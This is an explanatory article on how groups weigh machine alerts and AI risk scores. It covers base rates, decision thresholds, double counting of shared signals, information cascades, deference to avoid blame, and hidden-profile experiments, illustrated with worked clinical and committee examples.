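# How Groups in Organizations React to Machine-Generated Alerts and Risk Scores

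## What an alert tells a group, and what counts as overreaction

Hospitals, banks, airports and armed forces use machines to detect rare but serious events, such as a patient's sudden decline, a fraudulent transfer or a missile launch. The output often goes to several people, who must decide together what to do. Researchers have studied individual operators for decades and found that some trust a machine even when their own instruments contradict it, while others disregard a machine that performs better than they do. Research on how groups respond began more recently.

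An *alert* is a message that a machine sends when a measured or computed value crosses a set threshold. A *risk score* is a number, computed from data, that estimates how likely a bad outcome is. Many alerts are risk scores with a threshold attached. An *AI advisor* is an AI system that gives a group recommendations, forecasts or arguments but leaves the decision to people.

### From the sensor to the decision

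Suppose a hospital computer reads each patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results and estimates the chance of a dangerous infection. At two in the morning, one patient's score rises from 22% to 31%. This crosses the hospital's 30% threshold, so the computer pages the nurse, the junior doctor and the consultant on call. The three discuss by phone whether to start treatment, order another test or wait.

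Errors can enter at every step, and the group is responsible for only some of them. A loose sensor can give a false pulse. The model's developers may have trained it on patients unlike this one. Whoever set the threshold made a trade-off, because a lower threshold catches more infections but also produces more false alerts. The page may show a score of 31% and a score of 95% as the same red banner, so nobody on the call knows how far the patient's score was above the threshold. During the call, the nurse may not mention that the patient has just come back from physiotherapy, which would explain the pulse. And three people who judge the danger correctly can still choose the wrong response.

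### Ten thousand cases

To judge whether the three overreacted, we need to know how likely the alert was to be correct. As an example, a machine checks 10,000 cases, of which 1% are real. That 1% is the *base rate*, the share of all checked cases that are real. The machine flags 90% of the real cases and 5% of the rest.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not real | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
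| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alerts, 90 are true, so the *positive predictive value* (the share of alerts that are true) is about 15%.

Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before the alert, the odds that a case is real are 1 to 99. The machine is 18 times as likely to flag a real case as a harmless one (90% against 5%), so an alert multiplies the odds by 18, to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. The alert is therefore strong evidence for an event that remains unlikely. The absence of an alert is also informative, since only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged cases are real, about one in a thousand. The share of true alerts also depends on the base rate. With the same machine, two in three alerts would be true at a base rate of 10%, and fewer than one in fifty at 0.1%.

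In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares (2015) uses an imaginary air cargo scanner with almost the same figures (90 threats caught, 500 false alarms) to explain why developers and operators of such systems disagree. Developers look at the share of threats the scanner catches, which is an excellent 90%, while operators look at the share of alarms that justify opening a crate, which is a dismal 15%. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had already noted that even very sensitive detectors produce mostly false warnings when danger is rare, and that operators often respond slowly or not at all.

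*Overreaction* means shifting beliefs or actions further toward a signal than its reliability and the consequences of error justify. Someone who knows only that the alert sounded has overreacted in belief if they now put the chance of a real event at 60%, and underreacted if they move from 1% to 5%. The easiest mistake is to read the 90% detection rate as the chance that the alert is true, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

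People sometimes err downward, though. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about a fact that was as likely to be true as false. People overreacted to weak signals, in the extreme treating them as twice as strong as they were, and underreacted to signals that are right more than about 64% of the time. The alert in the example is far stronger. Starting from even odds, it would be right about 95% of the time. If the study's fitted curve carried over to a 1% base rate (a stretch, since the main experiment started from even odds), people would treat the factor of 18 as roughly 7. Someone who remembered the base rate would then end near 7%, half of what the alert warrants, while someone who forgot it would end near 88%. For rare events, misjudging the machine's accuracy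 matters much less than forgetting how rare the event is.

### Believing and acting

Whether a 15% chance is worth acting on depends on how harmful a miss would be compared with a needless response. Most fire alarms are false, as Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* points out, but people sensibly leave the building anyway, because leaving is a small inconvenience and staying could be very harmful. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) quantifies this trade-off. A man who would accept a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, and refuse it below that, is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. In general, if a miss is *k* times as harmful as a needless response, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 1/(*k* + 1).

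We can apply this to the 10,000 cases by counting the burden of a needless response as 1 unit, assuming that responding to a real case prevents all the harm, and leaving out the burden of necessary responses. A group that responds to every alert then bears the burden of 495 needless responses and the harm from the 10 real cases that the machine missed. A group that ignores every alert bears the harm from all 100 real cases.

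| Cost of one miss | Respond to every alert | Ignore every alert |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 525 | 300 |
| 5.5 units | 550 | 550 |
| 20 units | 695 | 2,000 |

Responding to every alert and ignoring every alert are equally good policies when a miss is 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm (495 false alarms divided by 90 correct alerts). If a miss is 20 times as bad, responding to every alert is clearly right, even though more than five in six alerts are false.

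A team can therefore overreact in belief without overreacting in action, or the other way round. A team that is sure the alert is real and evacuates the building has overreacted in belief, but a well-informed team may have evacuated too. A team that correctly puts the chance at 15% and shuts down a factory, when missing a real problem would do only three times as much harm as the shutdown, has overreacted in action alone. It also follows that a false alarm does not prove people were wrong to act on it.

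Many groups can also check whether an alert is true. Cazares adds a second, more expensive scanner that examines only the crates the first one flagged. False alarms drop from 500 to 25, and the share of alarms that are true rises from 15% to 78%, but the system misses two more threats. These calculations leave out alarm fatigue, the effect of earlier false alarms on how a group responds to later alerts.

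### Overweighting, cascading, deferring and ignoring

Suppose the three clinicians end their call agreeing that the patient certainly has an infection. They could have reached that conclusion in different ways. In *overweighting*, each of them separately overestimates how reliable the alert is. In *cascading*, the nurse has doubts but keeps quiet after hearing the two doctors accept the alert. In such an information cascade, people follow earlier choices and stop revealing what they know themselves. In *deferring*, the group stops weighing evidence at all because the number looks objective. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* gives the example of software that labels an essay "AI content: 87%", a figure that seems precise and authoritative even to teachers who know that such detectors make mistakes.

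A record of the decision would look the same in all of these cases, but a remedy for one may not work for another. Telling everyone that only 15% of alerts are true might correct overweighting, but it would not reveal what the nurse knew.

The opposite failure is ignoring a signal that deserves weight. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with the help of seven artificial advisers, and calculated the best possible use of the advice on each trial. Participants adjusted to how good each adviser was but still gave their own judgment too much weight, especially with the better advisers. Describing the adviser's abilities to them did not eliminate this.

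### How researchers measure reliance

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is *weight on advice*, the fraction of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A manager who expects 100 late deliveries, sees a forecast of 200 and settles on 150 has given the forecast a weight of 50%. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets and found average weights of 32% for advisors the experimenters described as poor, 37% for those described neutrally and 48% for those described as good. They excluded results from groups and pairs.

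The measure can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes. A manager who estimates 199, sees a forecast of 200 and revises to 202 scores a weight of 3. A high weight also does not necessarily show overreaction. In the same paper's simplest model, someone who considers the advice *r* times as precise as their own estimate gives it a weight of *r*/(1 + *r*), so a weight of 0.75 is right for a forecast that really is three times as precise.

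For yes-or-no decisions, researchers measure *over-reliance* as the share of a machine's wrong recommendations that people follow, and *under-reliance* as the share of its right recommendations that people reject. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that the field does not agree on how to score them. If a person and an AI system start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, ten of the studies would count over-reliance. Another ten use a stricter scheme that excludes the case because nothing shows that the machine influenced the person. The stricter scheme requires a record of what people thought before they saw the machine's output, which doesn't exist when an alert starts the discussion.

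Both schemes have a deeper problem, which is that they can count a group as over-reliant for choosing the better policy. In the 10,000 cases, a group that responds to every alert follows the machine in all 495 cases where the alert is false, so its over-reliance is 100%. Yet if each miss means a loss of 20 units, this policy has a much lower total loss than the other one in the table. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and cannot see the outcome in advance. It measures how often people go with the AI when they and the AI disagree, and defines over-reliance as doing so more often than the ideal decision-maker would. It then separates the payoff lost by following the AI at the wrong rate from the payoff lost by following it in the wrong cases,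 whatever the rate. A loan committee that overrules its software exactly as often as it should, but on the wrong applicants, has only the second problem, and urging it to trust the software less would not help.

*Automation bias* is using a machine's output instead of checking. It causes *commission errors*, in which people follow a wrong directive, and *omission errors*, in which they miss a problem because the machine failed to flag it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that their gauges could not. The aid failed to prompt them about six events, and they missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 among students without the aid. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that contradicted the gauges, and students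 followed it an average of 3.92 times. They still handled more of the 100 events correctly overall than students without the aid (88.67 compared with 83.68), so an aid can improve overall performance even when it causes automation bias.

Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias. With some exceptions, it also requires at least two competent people to separately verify certain biometric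 identifications before anyone acts on them.

### Where the evidence comes from

Formal models show which group failures are possible under stated assumptions, but not how common they are. Laboratory experiments can measure a failure because the researcher knows the right answer, but the participants usually have little at stake. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Logs of alarms and scores in use record professionals at work, but generally don't show what they would have done without the alarm or score. Records of missile-warning conferences and official inquiries describe real groups under pressure, but they cover only a handful of cases, which are not a random sample. Trials of remedies test whether a change in procedure helps, but so far mostly in small groups of volunteers.

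Studies of real meetings are scarce. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) examined 53 experiments on human-AI teams and found a strong preference for studying teams of one person and one AI system. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, found that every earlier study that it knew of had taken place under laboratory conditions. It then observed executive meetings that included AI, but at only one firm, Giesswein, an Austrian company with $85 million in revenue.

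## What formal models predict when everyone hears the same machine

A group can become far too sure of an alert even when each member, asked alone, would judge it correctly. Economists and statisticians study this by modeling what each person knows and hears from the others, then calculating what the group ends up believing.

### Counting one alert several times

The alert in the 10,000 cases multiplies the odds of a real event by 18, which raises a 1% prior (the probability before any evidence) to about 15%. Suppose three clinicians hear that alert, know nothing else about the patient, and each tell the others their estimate of 15%. The group's estimate should still be 15%, because all three opinions rest on the same alert.

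The answer would be different if each clinician had heard a different machine and the machines' errors were unrelated. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the rule for combining two such opinions: multiply their odds, then divide once by the prior odds, because both opinions already include the prior. With three opinions the group divides twice. What remains is the prior odds multiplied by 18 for every opinion:

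odds after *n* opinions = (1/99) × 18ⁿ

| Times the group counts the alert | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 to 99 | 15% |
| 2 | 324 to 99 | 77% |
| 3 | 5,832 to 99 | 98% |

A group that applies this rule to three opinions about one alert reaches 98% when it should be at 15%. Tammet and colleagues show that the correct rule for two opinions that repeat the same evidence is a geometric average of the odds, which leaves 15% at 15%. So the group has to know where each opinion came from before it can combine them correctly.

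In most meetings, members have the alert and some information of their own. Suppose each clinician has also noticed a different reassuring sign that divides the odds of infection by three. Each would then report odds of 6 to 99, or about 6%. Counting the alert once and all three signs gives less than 1%. But if the group treats the three reports as independent, it multiplies three factors of 6 and arrives at 216 to 99, or 69%. The group then believes infection is likely, even though each clinician's own evidence pointed against it. They would have avoided this by reporting only what they had noticed apart from the alert.

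Repetition can also lower a group's estimate. If the clinicians hear "15%" three times and each time take it to mean "probably not", they count the low base rate three times along with the alert. Multiplying the raw odds without removing the repeated prior gives a probability of 0.6%. Repetition raises the estimate only when people treat each opinion as a reason to move up from the 1% base rate.

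People responding to an alert don't multiply odds, so the argument needs some reason to think that they behave roughly as if they did. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) proposes that people fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. In its model, a person's influence therefore depends on both how well connected and how accurate they are. By that logic, a machine whose output reaches every member has a great deal of influence, whatever its accuracy.

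The error compounds when people speak one after another. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, model people who assume each earlier opinion reflects only that speaker's own information. If everyone has also heard the same alert, the first speaker counts it once. The second adds it to the first speaker's opinion, which already includes it, and therefore counts it twice. The third adds it to both earlier opinions and counts it four times, which raises a 1% prior above 99.9%. Eyster and Rabin's model includes only private information, not a machine's alert, but the doubling works the same way. In simulations of their main example, 11% of groups became completely certain of the wrong answer, in a setting where rational people would always have found the right one.

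### Seven people speaking in turn

Double counting happens only when people are wrong about where opinions come from. Two economics papers from 1992 showed that a group can fail to use most of what its members know even if nobody makes a mistake.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing between neighbouring restaurants, A and B. General opinion favours A very slightly, at 51 to 49. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that tip, which cancels her own tip for B, so she follows the slight general preference and also goes to A. The third person learns nothing from her choice, since she would have gone to A with either tip. Everyone else reasons the same way, and all 100 eat at what is almost certainly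 the worse restaurant.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this process in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In their model, people face a yes-or-no choice and can see what others chose but not why. A cascade begins when someone's choice no longer depends on their private information. From then on, choices reveal no new information, so everyone who follows is in the same position and the cascade continues even if the choice is wrong.

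Seven people must answer a yes-or-no question to which both answers are equally likely at the start. A machine is right 75% of the time, and each person's private view is right 70% of the time. All seven see the machine's answer and then speak in turn. If the first speaker privately disagrees with the machine, the machine's accuracy gives odds of 3 to 1 for its answer and the speaker's own view gives odds of 7 to 3 against it. These combine to 9 to 7 in favour, a 56% chance that the machine is right, so the first speaker sides with it. A first speaker who privately agreed would have given the same answer, so the second speaker learns nothing from the first and faces the same choice, as does everyone after. All seven therefore endorse the machine's answer, and the group is right 75% of the time.

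*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this in general for AI labels that mark online news as true or false. When true and false are equally likely at the outset, the cascade starts with the first person if the AI is at least as accurate as one person's private impression.

The seven people know much more than their answers show. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) applies to voters who are each more likely than not to be right and who err independently. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) explains that a majority of such voters is right more often than any one of them, and comes close to certainty as the group grows. If the seven people voted secretly on their private views, the majority would be right about 87% of the time.

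The best procedure also uses the machine. Its 3-to-1 odds are worth about 1.3 members' votes (the logarithm of 3 divided by the logarithm of 7/3), so the group should follow the machine when the vote is 4–3 and follow the majority when the margin is larger. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority is right, given its margin *d*, as 1/(1 + (*q*/*p*)^*d*), where *p* is each voter's accuracy and *q* is 1 − *p*. A 4–3 majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single member. A 5–2 majority is right 93% of the time, and still about 81% when the machine disagrees with it.

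| How the seven decide | How often they are right |
|---|---|
| Speaking in turn after seeing the machine's answer | 75% |
| Secret majority vote, without the machine | 87% |
| Secret vote, with the machine settling 4–3 splits | 89% |

In about 22 of every 100 meetings, the seven people who speak in turn all agree on the wrong answer, although most of them privately leaned toward the right one. Their unanimity is also likely to mislead anyone outside the room. A manager who mistook the seven endorsements for independent judgments would put the odds that the answer is right at (7/3)⁷, or about 377 to 1. The manager would then be 99.7% sure of an answer that has a 75% chance of being right. Lu and colleagues prove that this excess confidence grows with every person who joins the agreement.

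### What the result depends on

The result depends on how people treat the machine. If the machine were right only 69% of the time, slightly less often than a member, the first speaker would follow their own view and reveal it. A cascade would still form, but it would be based on more information, and the seventh speaker would be right about 80% of the time, more often than with the more accurate machine. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove the corresponding result for human leaders. Everyone from the third person on is better off if the first person to act is slightly less well informed than the rest rather than slightly better informed.

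The same thing happens if the machine stays at 75% but members treat it as slightly weaker evidence than their own views, and the group then reaches about 82%. Each member errs by underreacting slightly to the machine, but the group gains because their answers become informative. Banerjee uses the term "herd externality" for the harm a follower does to everyone later in line, and notes that people might agree in advance to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

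Actual behaviour seems closer to this second case. Lu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which groups of 11 people judged news stories one after another. The AI was right 75% of the time and people's unaided impressions were barely better than chance, so fully rational participants would all have followed the AI. The average participant gave the AI about half as much weight as their own impression, but roughly as much as the judgments of three or four earlier participants. About 20% of people gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, and one such person speaking early can start a cascade.

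The assumption of even starting odds matters too. For a rare event, the group may cascade toward the alert or away from it, depending on how harmful each kind of error is. If the alert raises the chance of infection to 15% and each of the three clinicians has a private observation that is right 70% of the time, a clinician who saw something reassuring puts the chance at about 7%, and one who saw something worrying puts it at about 30%. If a missed infection is 20 times as harmful as needless treatment, treatment is worthwhile above about 5%, so both kinds of clinician recommend it and neither reveals what they saw. If a miss is only twice as harmful, treatment is worthwhile above 33%, and both recommend waiting. The group then dismisses the alert even if all three saw something worrying, although their combined observations would put the chance at about 70%. If a miss is five times as harmful,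 the two kinds of clinician recommend different things, so the first to speak reveals what they saw.

Independence is the least realistic assumption. Dietrich and List object in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors and many expert panels judge a single shared body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, a larger jury does not help. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that as the correlation between members' errors approaches one, a committee of fixed size becomes no better than a single member, however many votes it requires. If the seven people read the same chart the same way half the time, and so contribute only one judgment in those cases, the secret vote would be right 79% of the time instead of 87%. The same problem arises between people and machines. A doctor who agrees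 with a risk score after looking at the pulse and blood tests that went into it adds little information.

Cascades also require that people hear conclusions without reasons. In a meeting, the nurse can explain that the patient has just come back from physiotherapy, and the others can take that into account. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that cascades are fragile because they rest on very little information. In the example of seven, suppose someone reports an observation that contradicts the machine's answer and is as reliable as one member's view. The odds that the machine is right fall from 3:1 to 9:7, and the next speaker who privately disagrees will say so. A cascade can therefore survive in a talkative meeting only if people keep their observations to themselves, perhaps because the group's agreement makes those observations seem irrelevant.

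### Following the number for protection

In these models, people want only to be right. Banerjee contrasts his account with an earlier one by Scharfstein and Stein, in which people herd because their rewards depend on convincing someone else that they are right. People who must justify their decisions may follow a risk score for a similar reason.

Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, argues that the authority of numbers in public life comes largely from distrust. Officials and professions can rely on judgment when outsiders trust them, but they adopt fixed rules of calculation when outsiders suspect them of bias or incompetence, because rules leave them less discretion that others could attack. Porter therefore sees the turn to numbers as a product of weakness, and describes the influence of cost-benefit analysts as power "grounded in a presumption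 of impotence".

His main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to show that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded its costs. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked competing with public dams and canals, sent representatives to Congress to attack the figures, and the Corps had to explain its methods in more and more detail. It also fought the Bureau of Reclamation, which builds irrigation dams, over a dam on the Kings River in California. The two agencies calculated benefits differently and got contradictory results. After more than a decade of open conflict, it seemed that only uniform methods could prevent another fight, although they would limit both agencies' freedom.

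American accountants went through something similar in the 1920s and 1930s, when some of their leaders argued that figures alone often mislead and that an accountant's professional judgment would serve investors better. They lost to regulators who wanted standard categories. Accountants also had their own reason to stay silent, since investors could sue them over a favourable opinion that proved wrong.

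Porter's evidence is historical and concerns numbers that people calculated by rule. If it also applies to alerts, which is an inference, deference should depend on how exposed people are to challenge and may have little to do with how accurate they think the machine is. Porter also notes that accountants make many hidden judgments while appearing to do routine sums. Officials who follow a score, according to the records, may likewise have used discretion in deciding what to enter into it.

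A payoff table shows how the risk of blame can change a decision. Suppose an alert has a 15% chance of being true, and a missed infection harms the hospital three times as much as needless treatment does. Investigators, however, blame a doctor 20 times as much for ignoring a true alert as for acting on a false one.

| | Alert true | Alert false |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the hospital if the doctor obeys | 0 | 1 |
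| Harm to the hospital if the doctor ignores the alert | 3 | 0 |
| Blame on the doctor for obeying | 0 | 1 |
| Blame on the doctor for ignoring the alert | 20 | 0 |

The hospital loses an average of 0.85 units if the doctor obeys the alert and 0.46 if the doctor ignores it, so it would prefer the doctor to ignore it. The doctor obeys because they expect 0.85 units of blame for obeying and 3.1 for ignoring it. In general, the hospital benefits from a response when the chance of infection is above 25%, but the doctor expects less blame for responding whenever the chance is above 5%. A doctor who understands the alert perfectly may therefore still act on every alert where the chance is between 5% and 25%.

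Meeting as a group does not necessarily help. If seven doctors share all blame equally, each faces a seventh of both penalties and the choice stays the same. But if they share the blame for needless treatment, while whoever argued against the alert takes all the blame for a miss, that person faces a penalty of 20 for a miss and 1/7 for needless treatment. Obeying is then safer for them whenever the chance of infection exceeds 0.7%. To safely ignore the alert, the lone dissenter would need private evidence of about 25 to 1 against it, compared with about 4 to 1 for a doctor deciding alone.

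Blame can also discourage people from acting when a machine gives no alert. If investigators excuse a missed infection because no alert sounded, but criticise doctors who treat without an alert and turn out to be wrong, a doctor is safest from blame doing whatever the machine indicates. Ordinary caution, by contrast, would lead to more treatment whether or not an alert had sounded. Where acting on a false alarm is more embarrassing than missing a real threat, as it might be for someone who closes an airport, the same kind of table predicts that people will ignore alerts they should act on.

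### When deferring is the best policy

A person deciding alone, whose private view is right 70% of the time, should follow any machine that is right more often. The accuracy a group should require depends on how well it can pool what its members know.

If group members can only speak in turn and are each right 70% of the time, Lu and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of about 84.5% for the machine's accuracy. Above that threshold, the group does better by following the machine at once than by treating it as weak evidence. The reverse is true below it, because the group gains more from correcting the machine's errors than it loses by overturning some of its right answers. If failing to correct a machine error is five times as bad as overturning a right answer, the threshold rises to about 96%.

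If seven such members can vote secretly, the group should follow the machine over a unanimous vote against it only if the machine is right more than about 99.7% of the time. But the benefit of voting becomes small well before the machine reaches that accuracy. If the machine is right 95% of the time, letting 6–1 and 7–0 votes overrule it raises accuracy only to about 96.3%. If it is right 99% of the time, the gain is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

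Members also lose nothing by deferring when they have no information that the machine lacks. Even when they do have such information, deferring can be sensible if those who overrule the machine would do so for their own benefit. Porter makes this point about tax, arguing that rigid rules may be less fair than a wise official's judgment, but that many people would find reasons to pay less if the authorities merely asked them for a fair share. A lender whose staff approve loans for their friends might likewise do better with a mediocre score that nobody can override.

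In the payoff table, deferring is best for the doctor personally but wrong for the hospital. If a miss really were 20 times as harmful as needless treatment, the doctor's and the hospital's interests would coincide, and deferring would be right. An observer therefore can't tell whether blame has distorted a decision to defer without estimating the harms.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

The models disagree about what members believe before they talk, how sure they become afterwards, and which changes would alter the outcome.

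| Explanation | Private estimates before discussion | Confidence after discussion | Change that should alter the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member overweights the alert | Too high | Still too high | Teaching members how often alerts are true |
| The group double-counts the alert | About right | Rises with the number who heard it | Asking members what they know apart from the alert |
| Members follow one another in a cascade | About right, but divided | Modest | Openly reporting one contrary observation |
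| Members defer to avoid blame | About right | Can remain about right | Changing who answers for which error |

Double counting and rational cascades differ in how confident people become. Eyster and Rabin point out that rational followers know their agreement is weak evidence. If they settle on the wrong answer 40% of the time, their average confidence in the answers they choose cannot exceed 60%. Groups that count one alert many times can be wrong and nearly certain, and a single contrary observation would barely change their minds.

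Cascading and deferring are harder to separate, because people in both situations may voice support for an answer they privately doubt. A secret ballot can't distinguish them, since it hides both members' views from one another and whom to blame. A better test would keep the names and speaking order the same, have members share all their observations, and vary only the penalties. Once members have shared everything they know, no one's information can be lost in a cascade. Members are deferring to avoid blame if they still obey an alert they agree is probably false and not worth acting on, but stop obeying when investigators start to weigh each error by the harm it does.

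## Experiments on how groups use outside and shared information

Psychologists and economists were studying how groups use information in discussions before anyone brought an AI advisor into a meeting. Some experiments gave groups an outside opinion and measured how far they moved toward it. Others gave all members some of the same facts and tested whether the group then neglected facts that only one member had. An alert resembles both kinds of information because it comes from outside the group and usually reaches every member. The two kinds of experiment suggest opposite predictions about how a group will respond to an alert.

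### Pairs and outside opinions

In *The Cost of Collaboration*, Minson and Mueller (2012) compared people who made estimates alone with people who made them in pairs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence*, 252 people estimated nine quantities about US geography, demographics and commerce, then saw the estimates of another person or pair and could revise their own. A $30 bonus in each round shrank as their errors grew.

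In Minson and Mueller's study, individuals gave an outside estimate a weight of 32.3%, and pairs gave it 19.5%. An individual who had guessed 40% and then saw a guess of 60% would move to about 46%, and a pair to about 44%. Pairs were more confident in their own estimates, and Minson and Mueller attribute the smaller shift to this confidence. But pairs were no better than individuals at telling whether their own estimate or the outside one was closer to the truth. Their final answers would have been significantly more accurate if they had given the outside estimate as much weight as individuals did.

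Critics replied in 2013 that a pair should give one outsider's opinion less weight than an individual should. If everyone is equally good at the task, an individual with one advisor should give the advisor's opinion a weight of 50%. A pair already has two opinions, so the outsider's is one of three and should get 33%. The critics reanalysed the results against this standard.

| Who judges | Who advises | Weight if all opinions count equally | Observed weight | Shortfall |
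|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | One person | 50.0% | 31.6% | 18.4 points |
| A pair | One person | 33.3% | 19.1% | 14.2 points |
| One person | A pair | 66.7% | 33.2% | 33.5 points |
| A pair | A pair | 50.0% | 19.9% | 30.1 points |

By this standard, pairs and individuals undervalued advice about equally. Both made the bigger mistake of giving a pair's advice hardly any more weight than one person's.

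Minson and Mueller replied that their pairs had not really contained two opinions, because the partners started talking without first writing down separate estimates and quickly lost their independence. Pairs' first estimates were off by an average of 40.4 percentage points, while averaging the estimates of two people who had worked alone would have given an error of 34.4 points. Minson and Mueller also calculated how much weight on the advice would have brought the final estimates to the right answer. For a pair advised by one person, it was 52.9%, which was not significantly different from 50%, so by this measure pairs were too resistant to advice.

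The critics then ran three experiments with 799 students, and in two of them some pairs wrote down private estimates before talking. Across all three experiments, the average error on the original type of question was 16.2 percentage points for individuals, 15.3 for pairs who talked straight away and 14.2 for pairs who wrote first. Pairs who talked straight away therefore improved on individuals by less than half as much as pairs who wrote first. Yet both kinds of pair were equally confident and treated advice almost identically. In one experiment, individuals gave advice a weight of 31%, pairs who talked straight away 21% and pairs who wrote first 19%.

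Pairs give outside advice about two thirds of the weight that individuals give it. This adjustment would be right if the partners' opinions were independent, but pairs make the same adjustment when those opinions are not independent. The correct weight for a pair depends on how much separate information the partners had.

The same reasoning applies to a machine's forecast. If *n* people have made equally good, independent estimates and the forecast is *r* times as precise as any one of them, the group should give it a weight of *r*/(*n* + *r*). A forecast three times as precise as one person's estimate should get 75% of the weight from someone working alone but only 30% from a team of seven. If all seven have read the same chart in the same way, their estimates count as one and the right weight is still 75%. Such a team would give the forecast far too little weight if it discounted it according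 to the number of members. The experiments used only pairs, so it's uncertain whether larger teams do this.

The timing of advice may also matter. In *Advice taking by groups*, Larson, Tindale and Yoon (2020) had individuals and two-person teams answer 15 general-knowledge questions. Half the teams had to agree on an answer before seeing any advice, and the other half were prevented from doing so. The researchers predicted that teams would discount advice more than individuals did if they had already agreed, and less than individuals did if they had not agreed and held rather different opinions. The results supported most of their five hypotheses and suggest that reaching agreement makes people want to consider the question closed.

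If software flags a borrower after a loan committee has agreed to lend, the committee is in a similar position to Minson and Mueller's pairs because it has a joint judgment to defend. Three clinicians woken by a pager alert have not yet formed one, so the comparison does not fit them. The advisors in these experiments were also strangers with no special skill at the task, and people may respond differently to a machine with a known record.

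### What everyone knows before the meeting

A *hidden profile* is a problem whose best answer becomes clear only if group members share facts that each of them alone knows. Stasser and Titus (1985) devised the classic version in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Students in groups of four chose among three fictional candidates for student body president. There were 16 facts about each candidate, some good, some bad and some neutral. Candidate A was the best, with twice as many good facts as B or C and the same number of bad ones.

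In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, the experimenters divided the facts so that each member got a misleading impression:

| | Good and bad facts in total | Good and bad facts each member read |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 8 good, 4 bad | 2 good, 4 bad |
| Candidate B | 4 good, 4 bad | 4 good, 1 bad |

Each member read two of A's good facts and one of B's bad facts, different ones for each member, so together the group still had all the facts. The experimenters warned members that the others might know things they did not. Members privately named their favourite candidate, handed back their sheets, discussed the candidates from memory and then chose one as a group.

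83% of groups chose A when every member had read all the facts, but only 18% did when the experimenters had divided the facts among members. Discussion made members' opinions worse, and in the version shown above it raised support for B from 61% to 75%. Afterwards, members also remembered more of the good points of the option their group chose, although most members had read these before the discussion. In a second version, the experimenters divided the facts so that some members would prefer B and others C, since disagreement might have led them to share more. Only 12% of those groups chose A. Across both versions, every group that chose A had at least two members who favoured A from the start.

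An alert sent to everyone is shared information, and it can create a hidden profile. For example, the three clinicians who had each noticed a different reassuring sign all put the chance of infection at about 6%. If treatment is worthwhile above 5%, all three start out in favour of it. If they told one another about the signs, they would put the chance below 1% and decide to wait.

Stasser and Titus explain the failure partly by how many people can mention each fact. Suppose each clinician has a 30% chance of bringing up any fact they know. The chance that at least one of the three mentions the alert is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, compared with 30% for a fact that only the nurse knows. In a team of seven, the chance of someone mentioning the alert rises to 92%, while the chance for the nurse's fact stays at 30%. People also tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer. As *Metacognitive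 Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* notes, groups repeat shared arguments more often, which gives members more opportunities to count the same alert twice.

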